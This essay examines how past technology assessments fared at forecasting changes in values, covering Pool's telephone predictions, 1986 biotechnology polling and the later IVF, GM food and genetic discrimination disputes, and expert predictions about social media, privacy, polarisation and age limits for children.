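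O'Neill had only six person-months and did little with the model. He collected 70 projected effects from a dozen publications and worked through one example, security and privacy, concluding that citizens should expect serious abuse of their rights unless somebody developed safeguards. He did not forecast whether citizens would care more or less about privacy as the networks grew. He acknowledged that his results gave directions rather than numbers and that the pilot was not a basis for policy. He also concentrated on professionals such as doctors, lawyers and managers, so he said little about family life.

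### How Pool assessed the telephone

A single study can look good or bad depending on which pages a critic quotes. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to avoid this in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), a retrospective technology assessment. In this kind of study, the assessor collects the predictions people made about a technology during a chosen period, both the failures and the famous successes, then classifies them and compares them with what happened.

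Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe Pool's procedure and reuse it. He gathered 186 predictions covering 65 years and recorded who had made each one and on what subject. He then sorted them into four types:

- The telephone will have a certain use.
- It will have a certain use, and society will change in a certain way as a result.
- Once many people have telephones, society will change in a certain way.
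- Anything else.

The second type is the most useful for studying values, because it states a mechanism that an assessor can check.

Pool found that the best forecasters considered both what engineers could build and what people would pay for. Alexander Graham Bell did this in his 1878 letter to investors, which described private homes and offices connected through a central exchange. Most predictions included little analysis of the market. Journalists and reformers hoped the telephone would defeat crime, but neither its developers nor law enforcement experts forecast this. Social scientists offered few significant forecasts.

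Knowledge of the market can mislead too. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued that America needed telephones because it lacked servants, whereas Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His reasoning about costs was sensible at the time, but he assumed the supply of cheap servants would not change.

Other evidence casts doubt on how much expertise helps. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise. Book and Frontani cite a later study in which high school seniors did as well as industry experts and academics at judging whether a technology would succeed. These findings are compatible with Pool's if his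 best forecasters stood out because they habitually asked about demand, a habit engineers do not acquire simply by knowing more engineering.

Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. For example, John Carty, an AT&T engineer, correctly thought in 1891 that wireless telephony was an interesting possibility. He also predicted a world telephone system that would make people adopt a common language or understand one another's, and unite them in a peaceful brotherhood. A worldwide system now exists, but it has not brought about that brotherhood.

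American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* (2025) describes how many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to bring concerts, news and plays into the home. Theodore Puskas started such a service in Hungary in 1893, and it gained more than 6,000 subscribers. People did want broadcasting at home, but radio, rather than the telephone, came to provide it.

Pool was cautious about his own verdicts. "Postdiction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, because even afterwards it is hard to tell what a technology caused. He argued that the telephone had helped cities both spread into suburbs and build skyscrapers, so forecasters who made opposite predictions could both claim success.

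Book and Frontani applied his method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, but did not grade them because most were too vague to measure. The measurable ones gave numbers. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted in 1992 that 100 million Americans would be online by the end of the decade, and a government survey counted about 116 million in August 2000. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion users worldwide by 2000, more than twice the real figure.

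Pool's collection also provides a baseline for judging how well the 1982 study identified issues. Elon University's history of the telephone lists what people had said it would do: help democracy and grassroots organisers, let people leave the cities and work more flexibly, build new communities, reduce loneliness, aid criminals and bring world peace. Privacy was also a major worry. Applying that list to videotex in 1982 would have produced the study's general themes of home working, new communities, privacy and citizen politics. Tydeman and colleagues improved on the list in two ways. Telephone users had feared that someone would listen to their calls, whereas the 1982 researchers saw that a household's ordinary choices would become a record of its preferences. They also saw that those choices could decide which news the household received.

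## Did biotechnology assessments foresee how moral views would change?

The Office of Technology Assessment paid a polling firm to ask the public for its moral views on biotechnology before most of the products existed, whereas analysts of home computing mostly had to guess at such views. The survey gives a dated baseline for judging forecasts of moral opinion. Disputes over in vitro fertilisation, genetically modified food, and the use of people's genetic information by employers and insurers show how such forecasts fared. The first dispute began well before the survey, and the other two came later.

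### The survey of 1986

The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), a background paper for two House committees, reports on a survey of 1,273 American adults. The polling firm Louis Harris & Associates conducted it by telephone between 30 October and 17 November 1986, after two days of focus groups and a trial run. The firm weighted the answers to match census figures for education, age, sex and race. The sampling error was two to three percentage points.

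Four in ten respondents had heard of gene splicing in plants and animals. Of these, 24 per cent thought it morally wrong to create hybrids that way and 68 per cent did not. Among those who had heard of ordinary crossbreeding, the figures were 26 and 66 per cent. A computer chose at random which technique each person was asked about first, so the order of the questions does not explain the similarity. The office's analysts concluded in the chapter *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology* that people who objected disliked manipulation of offspring by any method.

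People were more troubled by genetic changes to human cells. Forty-two per cent said such changes were morally wrong regardless of the purpose, and 52 per cent said they were not. But when the interviewers named a purpose, 84 per cent approved of stopping children from inheriting a usually fatal disease, and 77 per cent approved of reducing the risk of a fatal disease later in life. Most of those who had just called such work wrong approved of these uses. Only 44 per cent approved of raising the intelligence that children would inherit.

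The public was also willing to go further than the scientists. Researchers then proposed to treat only somatic cells, not germ line cells such as eggs and sperm, which pass changes to later generations. Asked about a patient with a usually fatal inherited defect, 62 per cent of respondents wanted doctors to be free to correct both kinds of cell, and only 8 per cent would have limited them to the patient's own disease.

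The office made almost no forecast from these findings. It stated that the paper did not discuss policy implications, and that opinion could shift after a cataclysmic event. Its one warning concerned distrust of federal agencies. If an agency called an altered organism safe for their community and a national environmental group disagreed, 63 per cent of people said they would believe the group and 26 per cent the agency. The chapter *The Future of Biotechnology* describes this distrust as a possible "serious stumbling block" in later debates. The warning identified an issue without forecasting how values would change, and the issue turned out to matter more in Europe than in the United States, where Harris had conducted the survey.

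Industry readers of the survey were less cautious. In *Public, Industry Agree on Biotech*, Richard Godown, who headed a biotechnology trade association, took its main message to be that knowledge dispels concern. The survey gave him some support, since 41 per cent of those without a high school diploma thought altering plants and animals wrong, against 13 per cent of college graduates. But the survey compared different people at one time. Used as a forecast, the comparison implies that objections should fade as more people go to college, and the share of American adults with a degree has roughly doubled since 1986.

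### The same questions, nearly

No pollster has repeated the 1986 questions word for word. The closest recent question about animals concerns cloning. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 27 per cent of Americans called cloning animals morally acceptable in a May 2026 poll, the lowest figure since the series began in 2001. On human genes, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* summarises a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, and Pew returned to the subject in a 2022 report.

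| Subject | 1986 | Later poll | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering or cloning animals | 68% "not morally wrong" | 27% "morally acceptable" (Gallup, 2026) | Cloning only, and asked of everybody |
| Preventing a grave inherited disease | 84% approve | 72% "appropriate" (Pew, 2018) | The alternative was "taking technology too far" |
| Reducing disease risk later in life | 77% approve | 60% "appropriate" (Pew, 2018) | The same |
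| The same, for babies in general | No such question | 30% good idea, 30% bad, 39% not sure (Pew, 2022) | Asked about widespread use and its effect on society |
| Raising children's intelligence | 44% approve | 19% "appropriate" (Pew, 2018) | The alternative was "taking technology too far" |

Americans appear to have become warier of altering children's genes, especially to enhance healthy children, and some of this change is probably real, but poll results also vary widely with the wording of the question. Center for Genetics and Society's *STAT-Harvard poll* (2016) reports that most Americans opposed altering the genes of unborn babies even to prevent serious inherited disease. BioEdge's *Survey* reports that a year later about two-thirds expressed at least some support for therapeutic editing and one-third for enhancement. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. A quantified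 forecast made in 1987 could therefore have looked right or badly wrong depending on which poll was used to score it.

In every survey that asked about both, more people accepted treatment than enhancement, so a forecaster who predicted only that this ranking would last would have been right.

### In vitro fertilisation: the uproar that faded

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told a congressional committee in 1974 that a successful embryo transfer would set off worldwide political and moral uproar. The American Medical Association called for a halt to IVF research. Most Americans objected to the idea in a 1969 Harris poll, according to a study quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

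Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup began a poll on IVF ten days later. Kiefer (2003) reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the birth, 60 per cent favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it. Just over half said they would have used it themselves. Gallup included a reason with each answer. Respondents could oppose IVF because it was "not natural", or favour it because it let otherwise childless couples have a child. The second reason is easier to sympathise with, so the 60 per cent may somewhat overstate support.

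Later writers disagree about what this episode shows. The study that BioEdge quotes cites a sharp turn in opinion as evidence that people can quickly come to accept an innovation they first resist. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls that account a rewriting of history, because the first reaction to an actual baby was approval. The Center campaigns against designer babies, so it has a stake in the answer, but the dates partly support its view. Opinion turned between 1969, when the question was about a laboratory idea, and August 1978, when it was about a healthy girl with grateful parents, and approval grew only slowly after that.

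| Year | Country and pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | US, Harris | Most object |
| 1978 | US, Gallup | 60% in favour, 28% opposed |
| 1981 | Australia | 77% support it for infertile married couples |
| 2001 | Australia | 86% |
| 2024 | US, Gallup | 82% morally acceptable, 10% wrong |
| 2025 | US, Pew | 42% acceptable, 47% not a moral issue, 9% wrong |

The Australian figures come from *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, the 2024 figures from Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, and the 2025 figures from Evans and Corichi's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026). In the 2025 poll, 14 per cent of adults under 30 called IVF wrong, against 7 per cent of those over 65. This gives forecasters reason for caution, because if people keep the values of their youth, as Inglehart holds, opposition may grow a little as generations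 replace one another.

The official inquiry judged the ethics better than Watson had judged the politics. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, set up a board of thirteen doctors, scientists and ethicists to hold hearings around the country. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that the board found IVF research ethically acceptable and opened the way to federal money. But no health secretary acted on the advice. The government let the board lapse in 1980 but kept the rule that such research needed the board's approval, which blocked federal funding until 1993. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* points out that press warnings and the objections of anti-abortion groups did not represent public opinion. Federal policy in the 1980s was also misleading, because it suggested that Americans disapproved of IVF although most of them supported it.

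The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report on infertility treated IVF as an established medical service with problems of cost, access and honesty about success rates. It also described for Congress the moral arguments over such matters as the right to reproduce and the status of the embryo, but did not forecast where opinion would settle. It chose its issues well. In 1992 Congress required clinics to publish their success rates. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law, and clinics there stopped treatment until the legislature gave them legal protection. Americans had accepted IVF by then, but three months later Gallup found them split on destroying frozen embryos, with 49 per cent calling it acceptable and 43 per cent wrong.

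### Modified food: the acceptance that did not come

With food, the error was the opposite. Companies in the early 1990s expected little trouble, and they had good reason to. In the 1986 survey, 87 per cent of Americans had approved of genetic manipulation to produce disease-resistant crops if it posed no direct risk to humans. People seemed to regard gene splicing as no worse than crossbreeding, and 55 per cent thought its risks greatly exaggerated. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided that most genetically modified foods needed no special label. Even in Europe, a tomato purée made from modified fruit sold well after two British supermarket chains introduced it in February 1996, clearly labelled and at a low price.

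The same survey also found that 82 per cent accepted small experiments with altered organisms, but only 42 per cent would let companies use them on a large scale, even if the environmental risk was very small. More people would accept a known one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a local species (40 per cent) than a risk of unknown size (31 per cent). The interviewers asked about producing altered crops and farm animals, whereas shoppers would have to decide whether to eat them.

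Late in 1996 the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asked Europeans about several uses of biotechnology. Fischhoff and Fischhoff (2001), in *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, report that between 54 and 83 per cent saw each use as helpful, and between 36 and 74 per cent thought it morally acceptable. Genetic testing for inherited disease ranked highest and modified food lowest. Their ranking includes cloned human cells and cloned animals, which suggests that they took part of it from the next round, in 1999. George Gaskell and colleagues, who analysed the 1996 answers in *Nature*, found that perceived risk was a poor guide to support. People would accept some risk for something useful, but did not support uses they had moral doubts about.

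Regulators and companies mainly answered questions about risk, but two events in 1996 weakened their position. In March the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, shipments from the United States brought modified soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya and unlabelled, so shoppers could not avoid it as they could avoid the labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. By the end of 1999 the large British supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

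The law followed quickly, and from 1997 the EU required labels on many genetically modified foods. It approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block further approvals. The freeze lasted until 2004. By then, a new EU law required sellers to trace and label anything with more than 0.9 per cent modified content.

Between 1997 and 2000, according to Fischhoff and Fischhoff, Europeans grew more pessimistic about biotechnology's effect on their lives, while their views of five other technologies stayed stable. They also rated its uses as less helpful and less morally acceptable. Their estimate of its riskiness hardly changed, so a company that tracked only perceived risk would have missed the shift. This pattern fits Gaskell's analysis and counts against the view that a food scare had simply frightened people.

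The office's warning about distrust of federal agencies describes the mechanism of this change well, though it concerned Americans. In 1994 a panel of lay people convened by London's Science Museum asked for clear labelling. In the Eurobarometer, optimism about biotechnology had been falling since 1991, so extending the European trend would have given a better forecast than any inference from American polls. That forecast would not have held for long, because general optimism recovered after 1999 while opposition to modified food persisted. In 2010 about six in ten Europeans still disagreed that modified food should be encouraged.

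Americans also turned out to be less content than their silence had suggested. Most ate modified food for years without knowing it. In 2018, after a long campaign over labels, 49 per cent told Pew that such food was worse for health than other food. Godown's rule that knowledge dispels concern also fits the evidence poorly. Fischhoff and Fischhoff found mixed evidence, with better-informed people sometimes more favourable to biotechnology and sometimes less.

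### Genetic discrimination: the warning that Congress heeded

The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the whole human genetic sequence, included the best-funded attempt to study a technology's moral effects in advance. James Watson, the first head of its American part, announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to ethics. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) received 3 per cent of the genome budget at the National Institutes of Health, and later 5 per cent. It paid for research, conferences and public education. One of its first priorities was fairness in how employers and insurers used genetic information.

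The worry was that once a cheap test could reveal a raised risk of cancer, health insurers might refuse cover to healthy people who had one, and employers might refuse them jobs. A task force that grew out of the programme reported on insurance in 1993. Members of Congress introduced bills from 1995 onwards, and in 2008 the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act passed the House by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate by 95 to 0. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, including family medical history.

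The Act has led to few complaints. The federal commission that handles job discrimination received 201 under it in 2010 and 333 in 2013, out of more than 90,000 complaints of all kinds each year, and the annual number has stayed in the hundreds. Many concern employers who asked about relatives' illnesses on a form. In the most famous trial, in 2015, an employer had tested two warehouse workers' cheek cells to find out who was leaving faeces around the building, a use of testing that nobody on the ethics programme had warned of. The jury awarded the workers about $2.2 million.

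A low count may mean that insurers and employers never wanted the information and the warning was a false alarm. It may also mean that they wanted it but the law stopped them, in which case the warning helped prevent what it predicted. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it misses people who never learned why they lost a job. Three comparisons are more useful than the count.

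Before 2008, many states had banned health insurers from using genetic test results and others had not. Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared the two groups in 2000 and found almost no well-documented cases of insurers using the results in either. This is good evidence that the danger in health insurance was small at the time, though tests were still rare and expensive, and insurers may have held back because they expected legislation.

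Employers' conduct before the Act is evidence to the contrary. In 2001 the commission sued a railway company, Burlington Northern Santa Fe, for secretly testing the blood of workers who had reported wrist injuries, to look for a genetic cause. The company settled for $2.2 million. This single case does not establish a trend, but it shows that at least one large employer saw a use for genetic information.

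The third comparison is with products the Act leaves out, including life, disability and long-term care insurance. It suggests that the fear had some basis. Life insurers in many American states may lawfully ask for test results. Australia also let life insurers use test results for years. Kristine Barlow-Stewart and colleagues had verified cases of unfavourable treatment there by 2009, and in 2024 the government promised a ban.

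The forecast of harm was probably exaggerated for health insurance in the 1990s but was borne out for life insurance. The forecast of what people would care about was more accurate. Several surveys found that most Americans have never heard of the Act, but some patients have refused to join genome studies for fear of insurers. The warning itself did some harm by discouraging them, since some feared things the law already forbade.

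Like the office's reports on computing, the programme did not foresee how many people would volunteer their personal information. Its early work on fairness dealt with institutions that would demand genetic information. By the mid-2020s, about 15 million people had sent their DNA to a single company, 23andMe, mostly out of curiosity about their ancestors. When the company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers did not know who would own their data next.

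### Heritable editing, still open

Harris's question about the germ line was hypothetical in 1986 but became practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A month after the announcement, most Americans still accepted editing to protect babies from disease and rejected it for making them smarter or taller, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Poll shows Americans support gene editing for health reasons only*. The office's "cataclysmic event" had arguably happened without changing how the public ranked these uses.

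The law remains strict, but the pressure on it is growing. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes work at the University of Cambridge on base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA. Focus on Reproduction's *European survey reveals broad support for fertility care* (2026) reports that a February 2026 Ipsos poll of adults in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy found broad support for genome editing as well as fertility care.

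Forty years of polls suggest that people will keep drawing a moral line between treatment and enhancement, but a newer experiment suggests that those polls may be the wrong evidence for this forecast. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in the United States and China. Most said they were more comfortable testing embryos for a disease than for a trait such as low IQ. The distinction largely disappeared when the researchers showed them the results for both and asked them to pick an embryo. The choices were hypothetical, but American companies already sell parents this kind of information about their embryos.

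## Did anyone foresee how social media would change norms?

Harris asked the American public about gene splicing before most of its products existed. The nearest equivalent for social media is a series of surveys on the future of the internet that Pew Research Center and Elon University have run since 2004. They surveyed experts rather than the public, but they asked about tolerance, openness and privacy while Facebook was still young.

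According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, published in December 2008, Lee Rainie of Pew approached Elon University in 2001 about doing for the internet what Pool's book had done for the telephone. Janna Quitney Anderson of Elon led a team that collected more than 4,200 predictions from the early 1990s. In 2004 the organisers asked most of the people who had made them, and some additional experts, for new predictions.

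### How the canvassings worked

Pew and Elon call these surveys canvassings. The organisers invite people who work on the internet or write about it, and those people decide whether to reply, so the percentages describe only the respondents. In the 2007–08 round, 1,196 respondents, 578 of them classed as experts, read short descriptions of life in 2020. They said whether they mostly agreed or disagreed with each and explained why.

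In the next round, over the winter of 2009–10, the organisers used what they called "tension pairs", two opposite statements about 2020 from which respondents had to choose the more likely one. They told respondents that some choices might be impossible, hoping to draw out fuller explanations. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Future of the Internet*, reported 895 respondents, 371 of them experts who had taken part regularly.

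The organisers did not present the statements as formal forecasts. They packed several claims into each one to provoke a reaction, so disagreeing was likely to be right. Four independent claims that each have a 70 per cent chance of coming true have only a 24 per cent chance of all coming true. A majority that rejected such a statement therefore deserves less credit than a majority that correctly accepted one.

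### Tolerance and political hostility

In 2008, experts considered a prediction that people in 2020 would be more tolerant, in great part because of the internet, and that this would be reflected in less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. Pew Research Center reported that 56 per cent of the experts mostly disagreed and 32 per cent mostly agreed.

American figures on the listed measures weakly support the majority. The FBI counted 7,783 hate-crime incidents in 2008 and more than 8,200 in 2020, but many police forces report them poorly. The murder rate rose from 5.4 per 100,000 people to about 6.5, entirely because of a jump in 2020. Some attitudes became much more tolerant over the same years, with support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rising from 40 to 67 per cent.

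Not everyone who rejected the statement expected more hostility. Tom Vest, a network architect, thought people would on average be about as tolerant as before. A smaller group forecast polarisation. Don Heath, a former president of the Internet Society, expected people at the extremes to become less tolerant of those opposite them, while tolerance grew within like-minded groups. Christine Boese, an information architect, wrote that online life was leading to "greater polarization of extremes, and less of the middle", reasoning that people with extreme views find more support online than face to face.

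Boese predicted the direction of the change and proposed a mechanism, and hostility between the American parties did grow. Pollsters measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro calculated that the average partisan rated their own side 27 points above the other in 1978 and 56 points above in 2020. But the gap had been widening for decades when Boese wrote, so extending the trend would also have predicted the right direction.

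Vogels, Rainie and Anderson asked Boese to look back on her prediction for *Predicting the Internet* (2020). She had expected polarisation to need the social distance of online life, and was greatly surprised when it spread into face-to-face relations. She also noted that feeds sorted by an algorithm were not yet a powerful social force in 2007–08. Her case is not typical of the canvassings, because Vogels and colleagues chose eight predictions to revisit and often interviewed people whose forecasts had held up.

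### How much did social media cause?

Researchers disagree about whether social media caused much of this hostility. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt it. They found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the demographic groups least likely to use the internet, notably older people. They also compared twelve rich countries over four decades. Although Facebook spread through all twelve, hostility between parties grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five others and fell in six, including Britain and Germany.

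Large experiments around the 2020 American election suggest the same. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months, and cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for others. Neither change had a detectable effect on hostility towards the other party. Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote had no significant effect on it either.

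Other experiments have found effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, which reduced their polarisation on political issues by about 0.16 standard deviations but did not significantly reduce their dislike of the other party. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-sort the feeds of about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point thermometer scale, and those who saw more cooled by a similar amount. The thermometer gap between the parties had widened by about 0.7 points a year since 1978, so two points equals roughly three years of change.

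Critics of the Meta experiments note that the company had emergency measures against inflammatory content in force during the study, which may have made the ordinary feed unusually mild. Experiments on individuals also cannot capture social media's effects on society as a whole, because somebody who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among voters, journalists and politicians who have stayed. On the other hand, an effect measured over ten days may fade, and leaving can make attitudes worse. In Bosnia, people who gave up Facebook for a week came to think less well of other ethnic groups, probably because they had little offline contact with them.

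Social media therefore probably added somewhat to American hostility, but the comparison between countries makes it unlikely to be the main cause. Boese correctly forecast the direction of the change, but the mechanism she proposed explains at most part of it.

### Openness, forgiveness and sharing

According to a second statement in 2008, people in 2020 would share even more about themselves, be comfortable trading anonymity for benefits, and be more forgiving of one another's pasts, so that an old indiscretion on YouTube would do less damage. Pew Research Center reported that the experts split almost evenly, with 45 per cent mostly agreeing and 44 per cent mostly disagreeing, so as a group they made no forecast.

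The sceptics' predictions were more accurate. In 2019, 81 per cent of Americans told Pew that the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. Forgiveness is harder to measure, but employers became more likely to look for indiscretions. In surveys for the recruitment firm CareerBuilder, the share of American employers who checked applicants' social media rose from 45 per cent in 2009 to 70 per cent in 2018. Among those who checked, the share who had rejected somebody because of what they found rose from 35 to 57 per cent. The public also came to see exposure as partly useful. In 2020, 58 per cent of Americans told Pew that calling people out on social media was more likely to hold them accountable than to punish people who did not deserve it.

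In the 2009–10 round, the organisers asked experts to choose between two statements about Generation Y, then in their teens and twenties. One was that its members would still be "ambient broadcasters" of personal information in 2020, even after they had families. The other was that they would have grown out of it. *Millennials will make online sharing in networks a lifelong habit* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that 67 per cent of the regular experts chose the first and 29 per cent the second. Most thought the benefits of disclosure, such as friendship, reputation and help, would outweigh worries about privacy. The dissenters expected careers, serious relationships and children to make people more discreet.

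Neither statement describes 2020 well. Generation Y did not leave, since 86 per cent of Americans of that age used social media in 2019. But many people now published less, and to fewer people:

- In 2016 the news site The Information reported that original personal posts on Facebook had fallen by 21 per cent in a year.
- Snapchat and Instagram built "stories" that vanish after a day, and much personal talk moved to private groups.
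- By 2025, according to figures Meta gave an American court, posts from friends took up 17 per cent of the time people spent on Facebook and 7 per cent on Instagram.

The majority was right that people would keep using the networks and half right about disclosure. Some respondents' predictions were closer to the outcome than either statement. Andreas Kluth, a journalist at *The Economist*, expected people to share more banal and less intimate things as they matured. Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher, thought the young would share less than they did at the time but more than earlier generations had.

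Evidence for this middle course already existed. Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti later published a study of about 5,000 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. Over most of that period, students showed less and less to strangers on the network while revealing more to friends. Facebook partly reversed the decline in sharing with strangers when it changed its settings around 2010. A forecaster who had separated the two audiences could have projected both trends, but the organisers' question treated "widespread information sharing" as a single habit.

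### Europe's bright and dark scenarios

European planners had thought about personal disclosure before social networks existed. In 2000, a group advising the European Commission on information technology commissioned stories about ordinary life in 2010, which 35 experts helped to write. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz et al., 2001) presented four scenarios of "ambient intelligence", meaning computing built into clothes, rooms and cars that would recognise people and respond to them. Because these are scenarios rather than predictions, they can usefully be judged by which conflicts they would have prepared a reader for.

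The story closest to social media is about Dimitrios, a 32-year-old office worker who wears a "Digital Me". The device learns from his daily life, answers calls in an imitation of his voice and trades information with other people's devices. When an old man nearby has left his heart medicine at home, Dimitrios's device tells the man's device where to find some, because Dimitrios takes the same drug, but withholds Dimitrios's name. Dimitrios can set three levels of privacy for three circles of contacts, and he meant to update his settings regularly but never did.

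Ducatel and colleagues assumed that people would accept such systems only if they trusted them and had an off-switch within reach. They imagined users consenting through settings chosen in advance, though Dimitrios's lapse suggests that they saw the weakness of this. They listed the ownership of personal data as a major political issue, but also wrote that the device's economic viability depended on "the free sharing of personal information and behaviour". They left open whether people would want to put their lives on a network.

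Some of the details proved accurate. Instagram introduced a "close friends" list in 2018, and two of the business models in the scenarios, advertising and free content from users, came to dominate. The assumption about trust was less accurate, because people kept using Facebook even though many of them distrusted it. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Pew found that 26 per cent of adult American Facebook users had deleted the app from their phones in the past year and 54 per cent had changed their privacy settings. Yet 68 per cent of American adults used Facebook in 2018, and 69 per cent did in 2021.

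The Commission then paid for a study of what could go wrong. *The dark side of ambient intelligence* describes the project, which five research bodies from Germany, Finland, Belgium, Spain and Britain began in February 2005. *Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in a book edited by David Wright and colleagues, explains the method. The team reviewed existing scenarios and often found drawbacks that their writers had barely noticed. After two workshops, the team drafted four new scenarios and checked whether the technologies were probable and whether newspapers had reported similar events.

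In the story of the Sebastiani family, trust is misplaced and consent means little. A website with a bargain offer hides a program that collects personal data, and companies pay well for the resulting profiles. The mother, Maruja, switches off most of her messages to escape advertising, so she misses one telling her that a good friend is in a pub nearby, and feels deprived and angry.

This episode shows a flaw in the earlier idea of an off-switch, because people who switch off lose something when everyone else stays connected. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured that loss in 2023. American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. They would have paid an average of $28 for all the students at their college, themselves included, to give it up together. Many users were therefore following a norm they would have preferred to end.

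The dark project covered politics more narrowly. *The potential dangers of ambient intelligence*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists five areas at risk: privacy, identity, security, trust and the digital divide. The list does not include hostility between groups of citizens.

### Age limits for children

In the scenario, the Sebastianis' teenage son Ricardo uses a printed image of his father's iris to fool a scanner, take over his father's identity and get past the parental controls on the family's internet. He then gambles and downloads pornography. His parents set these controls on their own equipment, and the scenario contains no legal minimum age for going online.

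None of Pew and Elon's ten pairs of statements in 2009–10 concerned age limits either. Two years later, *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (Anderson and Rainie, 2012) reported fears that constantly connected young people would want instant gratification and make shallow choices. Its respondents urged education reform as the remedy.

By the 2020s large majorities wanted legal limits on children's use of social media. In 2023, 81 per cent of American adults told Pew that minors should need a parent's consent to open a social media account. In Australia, support for a ban on under-16s rose from 61 per cent in August 2024 to 77 per cent that November in YouGov polls. Parliament passed the ban the same month, and it took effect in December 2025. The law penalises companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and does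 not punish children or parents.

Behaviour has changed much less than opinion. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the regulator's first results:

| Australians under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Most Australian children who had social media accounts before the ban for under-16s still had them or had opened new ones, and the regulator blamed the companies' weak age checks. The clearest falls were on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22 per cent of children were on Pinterest and that their use of AI chatbots had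 not changed significantly.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate University of Newcastle study that followed 408 adolescents. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 per cent had used somebody else's, much as Ricardo did. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The law may therefore have held back some growth in use, although the sample is small.

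iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government has defended its ban by comparing it with minimum drinking ages. The comparison has some force, because parents can still learn what others expect of them from a rule that is widely broken. It is unknown whether the ban has had this effect, since the published figures cover accounts and use, not what parents believe other parents allow. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws.

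Support for these laws rests largely on the belief that social media harms children's mental health, and researchers dispute that too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that it is a major cause of a rise in depression. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2011 to 29 per cent in 2021. Haidt puts the correlation between heavy use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.2, which would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in their mental health. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, using data on more than 350,000 adolescents, found that the use of digital technology of all kinds explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being.

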